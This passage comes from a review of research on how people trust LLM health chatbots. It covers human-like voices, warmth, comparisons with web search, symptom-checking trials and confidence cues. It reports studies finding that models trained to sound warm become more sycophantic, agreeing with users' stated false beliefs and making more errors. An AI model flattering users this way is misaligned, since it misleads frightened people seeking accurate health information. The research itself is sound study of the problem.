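The experiment also varied the advice itself. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that the researchers considered accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice 3.12 for credibility, compared with 3.46 for the expected advice. The gap was larger for chest pain than for diet, and about the same whoever gave the advice.

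Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message mattered more than the source. It did for whether people thought the patient should follow the advice, but the two had about equally large effects on credibility. The penalty suggests that people may believe what they expected to hear, in which case their trust will be accurate only when their expectations are. However, caution about chest pain is sensible, and the experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not measure a trust gap.

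### The friend and the health department

The study of community health workers in India did include wrong advice, and it found by far the largest effect of a human-like feature on the trust gap. Its participants were 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who link rural households with the public health system. They averaged 15 years' experience, and none had used an LLM chatbot before.

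In August 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues showed ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, images of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots that differed in name, picture and phrasing. Each was asked when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The neutral chatbot answered that it should be given at birth, or within the first year if missed. The second added that 84% of ASHAs in the area give it at birth. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA nearby. The fourth cited Health Department guidelines and displayed the department's emblem.

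When the workers compared the chatbots in pairs, the one that told stories about fellow ASHAs won 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the health department chatbot won 11. They said the first was like talking to a colleague. One worker, whose supervisor had scolded her in front of 15 others over a typing mistake, said she would learn faster from a chatbot that talked to her like a colleague. Another found the health department chatbot "too formal and heavy".

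Each worker then read four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow each one. Two concerned routine matters with clear answers. The other two were harder because official guidance clashed with local conditions, such as when a family opposes a hospital birth that the mother wants. Some of the advice was right and some was wrong.

| Voice of the chatbot | Routine: right advice accepted | Routine: wrong advice accepted | Routine: trust gap | Harder: right advice accepted | Harder: wrong advice accepted | Harder: trust gap |
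|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| What most ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2 |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

The workers accepted nearly all the wrong advice when it came as a colleague's story and almost none of it when it came from the health department. Their acceptance of correct advice varied much less. A negative gap means they accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice.

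Suppose a chatbot gives correct advice 80% of the time and workers respond as they did in the routine task. With the colleague's story, 23% of the advice they accepted would be wrong, compared with about 2% with the health department's voice.

The exact percentages are very uncertain because they are based on few answers. On routine matters, participants accepted 18 of 20 wrong answers from the fellow ASHA and 1 of 11 from the health department. On the harder questions, they accepted 16 of 16 and 1 of 14. A difference this large on both sets of questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the colleague's story narrowed the trust gap compared with the neutral version is weaker (*p* = 0.095).

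The workers' explanations fit the theory of social habits. One said that when a friendly voice confirmed something she did every day, it was "just a quick yes". Another had never heard the chatbot's wrong claim about a missed measles-rubella vaccine, but assumed it was a recent update because a colleague had given the same advice. The official style instead reminded people of their training. One explained, "I slowed down and compared. That's how I saw the mistake."

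But the official and friendly voices differed in more than tone. They also gave different support for the wrong advice about hospital births. The official version included a claim that, under Rajasthan Health Department guidelines, ASHAs should not insist if the family refuses. An ASHA could recognise this as false because the department's own training covers it. The friendly version included a story about an ASHA at the local health centre who had stopped counselling a family that resisted. Nobody could check that story, and it may well sound like something a sensible colleague would do.

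The official voice may therefore have helped because these workers knew the official rules. A patient who doesn't know them has nothing to compare the answer with, and might accept a false guideline more readily than an unsourced claim. The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism shows how an official name can make an error more credible. Repeating the experiment with patients would show whether the health department's voice makes people more careful in general or only helps those with the right training.

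The workers also may not have been wrong to trust a colleague. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that ASHAs usually do well to follow one another's advice, since their peers know which solutions local families will accept. A real colleague also has to face them again if the advice is bad, whereas a chatbot that talks like a colleague gets their trust without that accountability.

### What warmth does to the answers

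The experiments on personality, persona and job titles, like the ASHA study, used answers researchers prepared in advance. When an LLM generates the answers, a warmer manner can also change their content. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested this on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o.

For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers took real conversations between people and LLMs and produced a warmer version of each reply. The rewriting instructions called for empathy, reassurance and a style like "speaking directly to a trusted friend", while keeping all factual details. The researchers trained each model further on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

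The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for the model and the type of question, the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points in the abstract.

The difference between warm and original models grew when the researchers added remarks like those people make in real conversations. It reached 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and 12.1 points when a message with a wrong belief was also emotional. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a health example. When asked whether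 coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one began by calling coughing an interesting response.

This matters for health because many people who ask about a symptom are frightened and already have a theory about its cause. Standard tests would miss much of the problem because they use neutral questions. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model got worse at general knowledge.

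Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned a human habit from their training text. People often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone to protect a relationship, so warm language and agreement tend to appear together in that text. Training a model to produce more of one may also increase the other.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers then trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The extra training alone therefore did not cause the increase, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

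These results may not apply to every friendly chatbot. A developer could train a model on replies that are both kind and willing to contradict the user, and newer models may balance friendliness and accuracy better. But accuracy fell in this study even though the rewriting instructions required the facts to stay the same.

Warmth slightly raised people's trust in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, but here it made the models less accurate. Someone choosing between two versions of the same model by their manner could therefore end up trusting the less accurate one more.

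### When people would otherwise not ask

Trust also affects whether people are willing to ask a question in the first place. The chatbot in Pakistan covered a subject that many families and schools there don't discuss. It ran on WhatsApp, understood Urdu written in the Latin letters people use for texting, and used material that a gynaecologist had reviewed.

The chatbot was given a gender by accident, because Urdu verbs show the speaker's gender and it used the feminine form when referring to itself. One participant had felt awkward about asking personal questions until she noticed. "I found out that it was a female," she said. "Then I started questioning." Most women in Pakistan prefer a female gynaecologist, so the chatbot's apparent gender matched an existing preference. Other participants thought of it as a machine and used it anyway.

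More human-like features would not always have helped. One woman didn't want to use a voice feature because she would have to say her problem aloud, and six of the 13 shared their phones with a mother or sister.

Several participants checked the chatbot's answers on Google or with relatives, so those who felt comfortable asking it questions did not always believe its replies. But one woman looked up only one answer, found that it matched, and concluded that the rest would be correct too. The study had 13 users, no comparison group and no test of wrong answers, so it can't show whether their trust was well placed.

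The ASHAs gave similar reasons for liking the friendly chatbot. One said she could ask it about vaginal discharge and family planning without the judgment she might feel from a doctor or the official version. The animated character in the clinical trials study may also have helped people with low health literacy. Without a human-like chatbot, these users might rely on a family myth or get no answer at all, so even a chatbot that makes some errors could leave them better informed.

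A chatbot might keep this benefit by inviting questions in a friendly manner and answering them more formally. Wadhwa and colleagues propose a chatbot that uses peer stories while someone is exploring a topic, then switches to an official voice with a citation when the conversation turns to a dose or a referral. They also suggest following a colleague's story with the relevant guideline. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment, and the second could backfire if the story made people read the guideline less critically.

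### Which features change the trust gap

The table combines these results with the experiments on speech from the previous section.

| Feature | Effect on trust or acceptance | Effect on the trust gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answers | Higher in large experiments, no clear difference in a small one | Smaller |
| Robot body | Lower than text in one small study | Unknown |
| Competent or careful manner | Much higher | Unknown |
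| Warm or friendly manner | Slightly higher or no clear difference | Unknown |
| Anxious or very outgoing manner | Lower | Unknown |
| Title of "AI nurse" | No clear difference from ChatGPT | Unknown |
| A colleague's voice, for health workers | Higher | Probably smaller |
| Health department's voice, for health workers | Lower, because they rejected wrong advice | Much larger |

Researchers have measured the trust gap for very few of these features. The most important one missing is a competent manner, which had the largest effect on trust. A person's precise, well-organised answer is a fairly good sign that they know the subject. But an LLM's wrong answers can be as precise and well organised as its right ones, so the manner people trust most may do little to help them judge which answers to believe.

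## Which gives people more accurate health information?

LLMs have answered simple health questions correctly more often than the top pages of a web search. But in the largest trial with members of the public, people who used an LLM to work out what might be causing a set of symptoms did worse than people who used other sources, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

Both findings can be true because the first is about how accurate the answers were when the questions were complete and well worded, while the second is about how accurate users' conclusions were. Those conclusions also depend on what people ask and how they interpret the reply.

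### Scoring links and written answers on the same questions

*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) tested four search engines and seven LLMs on 150 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. A third of the questions were about COVID-19. All of them came from a research competition on health misinformation, whose organisers had recorded the answers that matched the medical consensus.

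Lists of links were harder to score than an LLM's yes or no. For each question, the researchers collected the top 20 pages from each of Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. One program picked out the relevant passages, and GPT-3 then recorded whether they answered yes, no or neither. No person checked GPT-3's labels, so some of the scores may be wrong.

The search engines scored 50 to 70%, and the LLMs about 80%. However, pages that didn't answer the question were counted as failures, just like pages with a wrong answer. For each set of 50 questions, an average of 15 to 20 of the pages at any given position in the rankings had no clear answer. If 33 of 50 pages give an answer and 28 of those are right, the search engine scores 56%, although 85% of its answers are right. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues left out the pages without an answer, all four search engines scored between 80 and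 90%.

Much of the LLMs' lead therefore came from answering nearly every question. A page that doesn't answer the question wastes the reader's time, but it is less dangerous than a wrong answer.

The researchers also simulated two kinds of search user. The "lazy" user accepted the first clear answer, usually after one or two pages. The "diligent" user went with the majority of three clear answers, which took four to six pages, but made no fewer wrong decisions. Both were right less often than the LLMs, even though they could skip useless pages. But the simulated users believed every page equally, whereas real people can give more weight to a hospital's page than to a stranger's post, as participants did when they rated mock Google results about COVID-19.

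The LLMs' scores also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried each question with no context, with a "non-expert" context, and with an "expert" context that steered the model towards reputable sources. On the 50 questions from 2022, ChatGPT got 76% right with no context and 90% with the expert context. GPT-4 stayed between 86 and 88%, while an older GPT-3 model ranged from 48 to 76%. Even with the expert context, GPT-4 got only 68% of the 2021 questions right. Few people write expert prompts, so ChatGPT's score without context is probably closer to what ordinary users would have got.

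All the models got some of the same questions wrong. The most common error was contradicting the medical consensus, as when GPT-4 said that evening primrose oil may help with eczema. Other errors were less serious. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models warned against swallowing it. This counted as wrong because bleach kills the virus on surfaces, but following the advice would not harm anyone.

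The search engines also did badly on the questions that the LLMs got wrong. In the 2022 set, 60% of the top ten results were correct on average, but only 4% were correct for these questions. Each set had only one to three such questions, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, someone who checks a chatbot's worst answers on the web may find the same mistakes there.

### Why two tests from 2026 reached opposite verdicts

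In a *BMJ Open* study, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 medical questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. CIDRAP covered the study in April 2026 under the headline *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did not differ significantly overall, although Grok gave more of the highly problematic answers.

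These figures come from a deliberately hard test. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, which all attract misinformation, and the researchers worded them to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives two examples, one about whether 5G causes cancer and one about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. A good answer to the second has to reject the premise that raw milk has those benefits. In the study of warm chatbots, LLMs also made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief.

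According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers rated answers for accuracy and completeness, so an accurate but incomplete answer could lose marks. The chatbots did better on closed questions than on open ones. They were strongest on vaccines and cancer and weakest on nutrition and athletic performance, where there may be less settled guidance for a model to learn from.

The study shows how often these chatbots failed when asked loaded questions. This matters because people do ask such questions, but the result doesn't mean that half of all health answers are bad. The chatbots also gave few signs of doubt, declining to answer only twice in 250 attempts. None produced a fully accurate list of references.

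A benchmark published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 gave a much more favourable picture. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues tested three general-purpose LLMs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for doctors. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes three sets of questions:

- 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from a test called MedQA.
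- 500 items from HealthBench, a test developed by OpenAI that judges whether open-ended replies are appropriate, safe and useful.
- 100 questions that practising doctors had asked an LLM during their work. Twelve clinicians rated the replies without knowing which system had written them.

The general-purpose models did better than the clinical products on all three tests. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while both clinical products scored just over 60%.

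The comparison with the clinical products is disputed. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer wrote that the paper's first version contained "fundamental flaws". The high exam scores are less controversial, and the same reviewer accepted that LLMs may well score highly on standard tests.

Several differences could explain why the two tests gave different results. The models in the benchmark were about a year newer. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one correct answer, whereas a question about raw milk encourages an answer based on a false idea. The doctors' questions were also probably more precise than those of someone who had just read a rumour. Researchers would need to put the same loaded questions to both generations of models to tell how much of the difference comes from better models.

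### How accurate are AI summaries in search results?

The *Nature Medicine* benchmark also included Google's AI Overviews. The two clinical products performed "comparably" to them on the doctors' 100 questions, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). Since the clinicians rated the three general-purpose LLMs above the clinical products, the AI Overviews were probably also worse than the best chatbots' answers.

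This is limited evidence about the summaries that patients see. The questions came from doctors, who use technical terms and know which details matter. The doctors had also chosen to ask an LLM, so the set may leave out questions they would have typed into a search engine. The clinicians judged the quality of whole replies, which is broader than whether each claim was true.

An AI summary can also go wrong because of the pages it draws on. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested this by giving five LLMs passages from Google's top results along with questions from three sets. On the COVID-19 set, four of the five did worse with a passage than without one. The passages tended to help on the other two sets, especially for the weakest model, whose accuracy on the 2021 questions rose from 36% to over 70%. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, partly because each set had only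 50 questions.

The quality of the passages made a clearer difference. The LLMs rarely failed when the researchers supplied three passages that all gave the right answer, but accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, most of all on the 2020 and 2021 questions. The models often followed the passages over what they had learned in training.

Generative search can therefore be more accurate than a chatbot without web access when good pages exist, and less accurate when a false claim dominates the results. The unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews are a separate problem. Checking the citations would reveal where a summary misreports a page, but not where it correctly repeats a page's false claim.

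### Voice assistants in 2018

Even an accurate system can lead someone to a bad decision, as an early study of voice assistants showed. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues asked 54 people to use Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant to decide what to do in situations involving medicines or emergencies. Participants chose an action in only 168 of 394 tasks. A doctor and a pharmacist judged that 49 of those actions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have been fatal. These ratings assumed the worst case, and the researchers had written tasks that they knew the assistants couldn't handle.

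In one task, an elderly man clutches his chest and falls down. Siri misheard the participant's description, so the participant asked a simpler question about what to do if "a guy falls down". Siri found web pages about falls, and the participant decided to keep the man still and check for bleeding. The advice suited the simpler question, which didn't mention the man's chest. In the most common type of harmful case, people left out a detail from the start and got an answer that was correct for what they had asked.

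Participants trusted Siri the most, partly because it showed them web pages to choose from. Siri also led to the most potentially harmful decisions (27, compared with 20 for Google Assistant and two for Alexa), but it gave people something to act on far more often. When people settled on an action, it was potentially harmful 27% of the time with Siri and 35% with Google Assistant, and potentially fatal 18% of the time with Siri and 12% with Google Assistant. Alexa led to few potentially harmful decisions mainly because it failed at 92% of its tasks.

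### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

LLMs removed many of the old problems with understanding speech and finding an answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether that was enough to give people accurate health information in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors helped them write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is exhausted and constantly out of breath.

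The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to imagine facing the situation at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as look after themselves, see a GP or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. Those in the last group, the control, relied mostly on web search or what they already knew.

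The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports each model's results.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
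| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition 47% of the time, at least 12 percentage points more often than people using any of the LLMs. With over a thousand participants, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. People using an LLM did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action.

In its summary, the research group concludes that people are "better off" using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming the condition. For choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient's safety, the trial shows no benefit from LLMs but doesn't establish that they made people's choices worse.

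The control group's results also don't measure web search alone, because its members could use any method they wanted. Some may have recognised the condition without looking anything up, or used a health website they already knew. The trial compares LLMs with what people would otherwise do, which is more useful for deciding whether to recommend a chatbot than for ranking chatbots against Google.

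### Where the information got lost

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 19 out of 20 cases, but people using them did so in at most about a third. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes responded with misleading or incorrect information.

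Participants did not always give the model all the relevant information. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant left out details of where the pain was, and Command R+ missed the diagnosis. A doctor would ask about this, because the location of stomach pain is one of the main clues to its cause, but the participant may not have known that.

Small differences in wording also changed the replies. GPT-4o treated nearly identical headaches as an emergency in one conversation and as something minor in another, depending partly on whether the headache was said to have come on "suddenly". A sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding on the brain, so that word should affect a model's reply. But a frightened person might write "terrible" or "the worst ever" and not think to mention how fast the pain began.

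Participants also lost information from the models' replies, and could settle on a different condition even after a model had suggested the correct one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, but participants adopted only 1.33, and only about a third of those were correct. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

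This loss explains the results for identifying conditions better than the results for choosing a course of action. People using the LLMs scored at least 60 percentage points below the models on conditions, but only about 12 points below on the course of action. The models' advice about what to do was wrong more than 40% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong plan.

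Tests without real people failed to predict these problems. The models had done well on medical exam questions, and when the researchers had other LLMs play the part of patients, these simulated patients did better than the human participants. An LLM playing a patient probably reports symptoms more completely and reads the whole reply, so it doesn't make the mistakes people made in the trial.

The trial was artificial in some ways that may have made the LLMs look worse. Participants acted out a written illness, whereas someone with a real stomach ache can feel where it hurts and answer a question about it. They also used the models without the background instructions that shape how a product such as ChatGPT responds. However, real patients may be in pain or panicking, which could make them worse at describing their symptoms.

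### Finding services with Copilot and Google

Many health questions are about services rather than symptoms, such as where to find a clinic or how to apply for financial help. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) compared Microsoft Copilot, a generative search tool, with Google on such questions. The 97 participants lived in Queensland and took part between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 47 to Copilot and 50 to Google, and asked the Google group to use a private browser window to keep AI Overviews from appearing.

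Participants read about five fictional people in rural or regional areas. Hamid, for example, uses a wheelchair after a car accident and needs help paying for travel while he looks for work. Participants had to list the factors that would determine whether he qualified for an allowance, and find a phone number that someone who struggles with English could call.

| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
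| Telehealth physiotherapy clinics found (out of 2) | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| Nearby aged care providers found (out of 2) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Named the right service for aged care applications | 84% | 58% |
| Eligibility criteria listed for the mobility allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| Gave a correct helpline number | 64% | 79% |
| Fully identified a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% |
| Fully identified the right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% |
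| Gave correct contact details for the travel subsidy | 40% | 50% |

Average accuracy across the eight tasks was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. That difference is far too small to establish with 97 participants. Copilot did clearly better on two tasks, naming the aged care service and listing the criteria. Google did better on all three tasks that required a phone number, address or other contact detail. None of those differences is convincing alone, but together they suggest that Copilot was better at gathering scattered rules into a list than at finding an exact detail.

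The scoring may have favoured Copilot. Participants gained marks for correct information but lost none for errors, so longer answers had more chances to score. The typical answer was 158 characters long in the Copilot group and 65 in the Google group, perhaps because people could paste in Copilot's reply. A stricter marking scheme might have removed or reversed Copilot's small lead.

Despite Copilot's accuracy, people were less willing to adopt it than Google, by 0.87 points on a nine-point scale. They also expected it to improve their quality of life less, by 1.05 points, and to take more effort to learn, by 1.01 points. The two groups did not differ clearly on perceived value, confidence in learning the tool, help needed or privacy concerns. Familiarity may explain much of the difference, since nearly everyone has used Google. The study did not measure how much people trusted either tool.

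Copilot's users scored higher than Copilot did alone, unlike the people in Bean and colleagues' trial. When Simmich pasted the same scenarios into Copilot two months earlier, it averaged 58.2%. Participants may have done better because they opened the linked pages, asked follow-up questions or tried again when an answer looked wrong. But the 58.2% average comes from only three attempts, and Copilot may have improved in the meantime.

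The tasks may also help explain why the trials' results differed. The Queensland participants started with a clear question and could check a phone number on an official website. Jennifer's users, who answered COVID-19 questions more accurately than web search users did, also started with a ready-made question. The people with symptoms had to work out which facts mattered and had no simple way to check a diagnosis. Chatbots may therefore help people more with questions they can already put into words.

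### What better models can and cannot fix

GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and the 2024 version of Copilot are well behind the models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes, given the high exam scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-4o and the other models in the symptom trial named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario, so greater medical knowledge could have raised that figure by only about five percentage points.

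Those models had much more room to improve in advising on the course of action, which they got right only 56.3% of the time even with all the facts. A newer model that judged urgency better could therefore help people even if they described their symptoms the same way.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models already have the necessary medical knowledge but fail to draw out missing details and carry the right answer through to the final decision. On this view, the next improvement must come from how a model runs the conversation. For example, it could ask where the pain is, when it started and whether the patient is pregnant, then end with one clear instruction. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes researchers who found that LLMs "collapse prematurely into single answers", whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open while they learn more.

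A chatbot that took a patient's history as well as a doctor does might identify many conditions without an examination. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. But those patients had already seen the doctor who wrote the letter, and the other 14 needed more, such as a physical examination or a test.

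*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians who watched every conversation never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can question patients without obvious danger. It doesn't show that the patients were better informed than they would have been after a web search, because the study had no comparison group. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at a single hospital.

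Most tests of newer models still do not involve patients. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, for instance, evaluated ChatGPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and three Chinese models on questions about a hip disease, but did not recruit anyone to ask them. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argued for testing how patients first describe a problem, but it still relied on Bean and colleagues' trial for evidence about members of the public. Repeating that trial with current models could easily give a different result, particularly if the models asked more questions.

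Even a model that asks good questions depends on what people tell it. Someone may hide how much they drink, misjudge a fever or stop replying before the important question. The person also has to accept the advice, and may prefer the more reassuring of two suggestions. People may also fail to notice that a suggestion is wrong, a problem that better average accuracy would make rarer but would not remove.

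Better models also help only the people who use them. In September 2024, Simmich found that every paid generative search tool tested was substantially more accurate than the free versions on the Queensland tasks. The trial used a free version because the researchers could not supply everyone with a subscription, and many patients don't use the best model available because they don't have a subscription either.

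## Can people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones?

In experiments, most people reject a chatbot's advice if it clashes with something they already know, such as the fact that heartburn can be a sign of illness. Far fewer notice a wrong drug dose. Researchers have tried to help with disclaimers, confidence labels, source icons and explanations of what can go wrong. Several changed how much people trusted chatbots, but only having the chatbot say it wasn't sure clearly led people to more correct answers.

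### Good and bad advice about five common problems

In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot replies (*But it sounded confident*, 2026). The researchers had used an AI tool to write three replies about each of five problems. Ten were accurate and five were inaccurate. Some sounded confident and others tentative, and about half carried a disclaimer.

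Participants trusted the inaccurate replies 2.0 points less than the accurate ones on a scale from 1 to 7. They also said whether they thought each reply was accurate, and these answers give a trust gap in percentage points for each problem.

| Problem | Believed the accurate replies | Believed the inaccurate reply | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% | 63 |
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% | 56 |
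| Rash | 76% | 22% | 54 |
| Child with a high fever | 68% | 17% | 51 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 75% | 36% | 39 |

Some of the errors were crude. The inaccurate reply about heartburn told the user to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", and few people believed it. The inaccurate reply about the headache blamed eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. That is reasonable advice for many headaches, though not for one that affects a person's sight. More than a third of participants believed the reply, and another 23% weren't sure.

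In Denecke and Gabarron's study, only 42% of participants disagreed with the inaccurate reply about chest pain, compared with 77% for heartburn. These results don't fit their suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily when a problem is widely known to be dangerous, like chest pain, than when it is vaguer, like heartburn. How plausible the error sounded probably mattered more than how dangerous the problem was.

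The order of the replies may have made the errors easier to catch. Everyone saw them in the same order, and their numbering suggests that each inaccurate reply came right after an accurate one about the same problem. Before seeing the bad advice about chest pain, for example, participants would have read a reply that warned of a possible heart attack and told the user to call emergency services. Someone using a chatbot at home gets one answer and has no correct version to compare it with.

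The size of the gap is also less certain than the reported confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.1 points suggests. Only five replies were inaccurate, so a different set of errors could have given a very different result, and the analysis didn't allow for this. The researchers, not clinicians, judged which replies were accurate.

Age, confidence in understanding health information and past use of chatbots for medical advice had no significant effect on trust. But the analysis tested only whether these factors affected overall trust in the replies, so it can't show whether people who understood health information better were also better at separating good advice from bad.

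### What tone and disclaimers changed

The confident and tentative replies got almost the same ratings. When the replies were accurate, people rated the confident ones 5.4 out of 7 on average for sounding confident and the tentative ones 5.3. Their willingness to follow the advice averaged 5.1 for the confident replies and 5.2 for the tentative ones. The inaccurate replies scored only about 4 for sounding confident, whatever their wording. People may have judged how confident a reply sounded partly by whether they agreed with it.

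However, the tentative replies were only mildly tentative, such as "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." Stronger wording had a much larger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used trivia questions. People relied on only 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 92% of those that began with "I'm completely sure it's". Judging by the percentages, each phrase probably got only about 25 responses, but chance can't explain a difference that large. A trivia answer of a few words also gives people little else to judge, whereas a reply about chest pain contains advice they can compare with what they know.

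A mild hedge might even make a wrong answer more convincing. Participants in the medical study were more willing to follow the two tentative errors than the three confident ones (3.7 compared with 2.6). The researchers didn't write the same error in both tones, so the confident errors may simply have been more obvious. But a claim that heartburn is never dangerous is easier to reject than a suggestion that a headache is probably eye strain.

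Disclaimers had no consistent effect. Among the seven replies that had one, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50%, for an accurate reply about a rash, to 89%, for the advice to ignore heartburn. The share was about as high for some replies without a disclaimer, including 88% for the inaccurate one about chest pain. People seem to have responded mostly to the health problem and the quality of the advice. The wording of the disclaimers varied, and no reply appeared both with and without one, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Denecke and Gabarron point out that many commercial chatbots no longer include medical disclaimers.

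### Answers that seemed as good as a doctor's

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reached a much less reassuring conclusion. According to the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, the researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had an LLM answer them too. Four doctors rated the accuracy of each AI answer with a yes, a maybe or a no. On their combined ratings, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

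The researchers then selected 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 of the HealthTap doctors' answers for three experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second experiment, people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They considered the high-accuracy AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones about as good as the doctors'. They were also inclined to act on the low-accuracy answers, some of which could have caused harm or sent them to a doctor unnecessarily.

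People may have trusted the accurate AI answers somewhat more than the inaccurate ones, but this pattern doesn't establish how much more. It does show that even the inaccurate AI answers stayed at or above the level people found acceptable from a doctor.

The doctors' answers did not set an especially high standard. They were short forum replies, and one, about how an American football player should tape his fingers, was full of typing errors. People found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' (about 4.5 out of 5, versus 4.3). If the doctors had written more carefully, the inaccurate AI answers might have looked worse by comparison.

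The "low accuracy" group also included some answers that may not have been wrong. For example, it included answers that one doctor rated "yes" and the other three rated "maybe". None of the four doctors had rejected these answers, so members of the public could hardly have been expected to reject them.

### What a reader has to know

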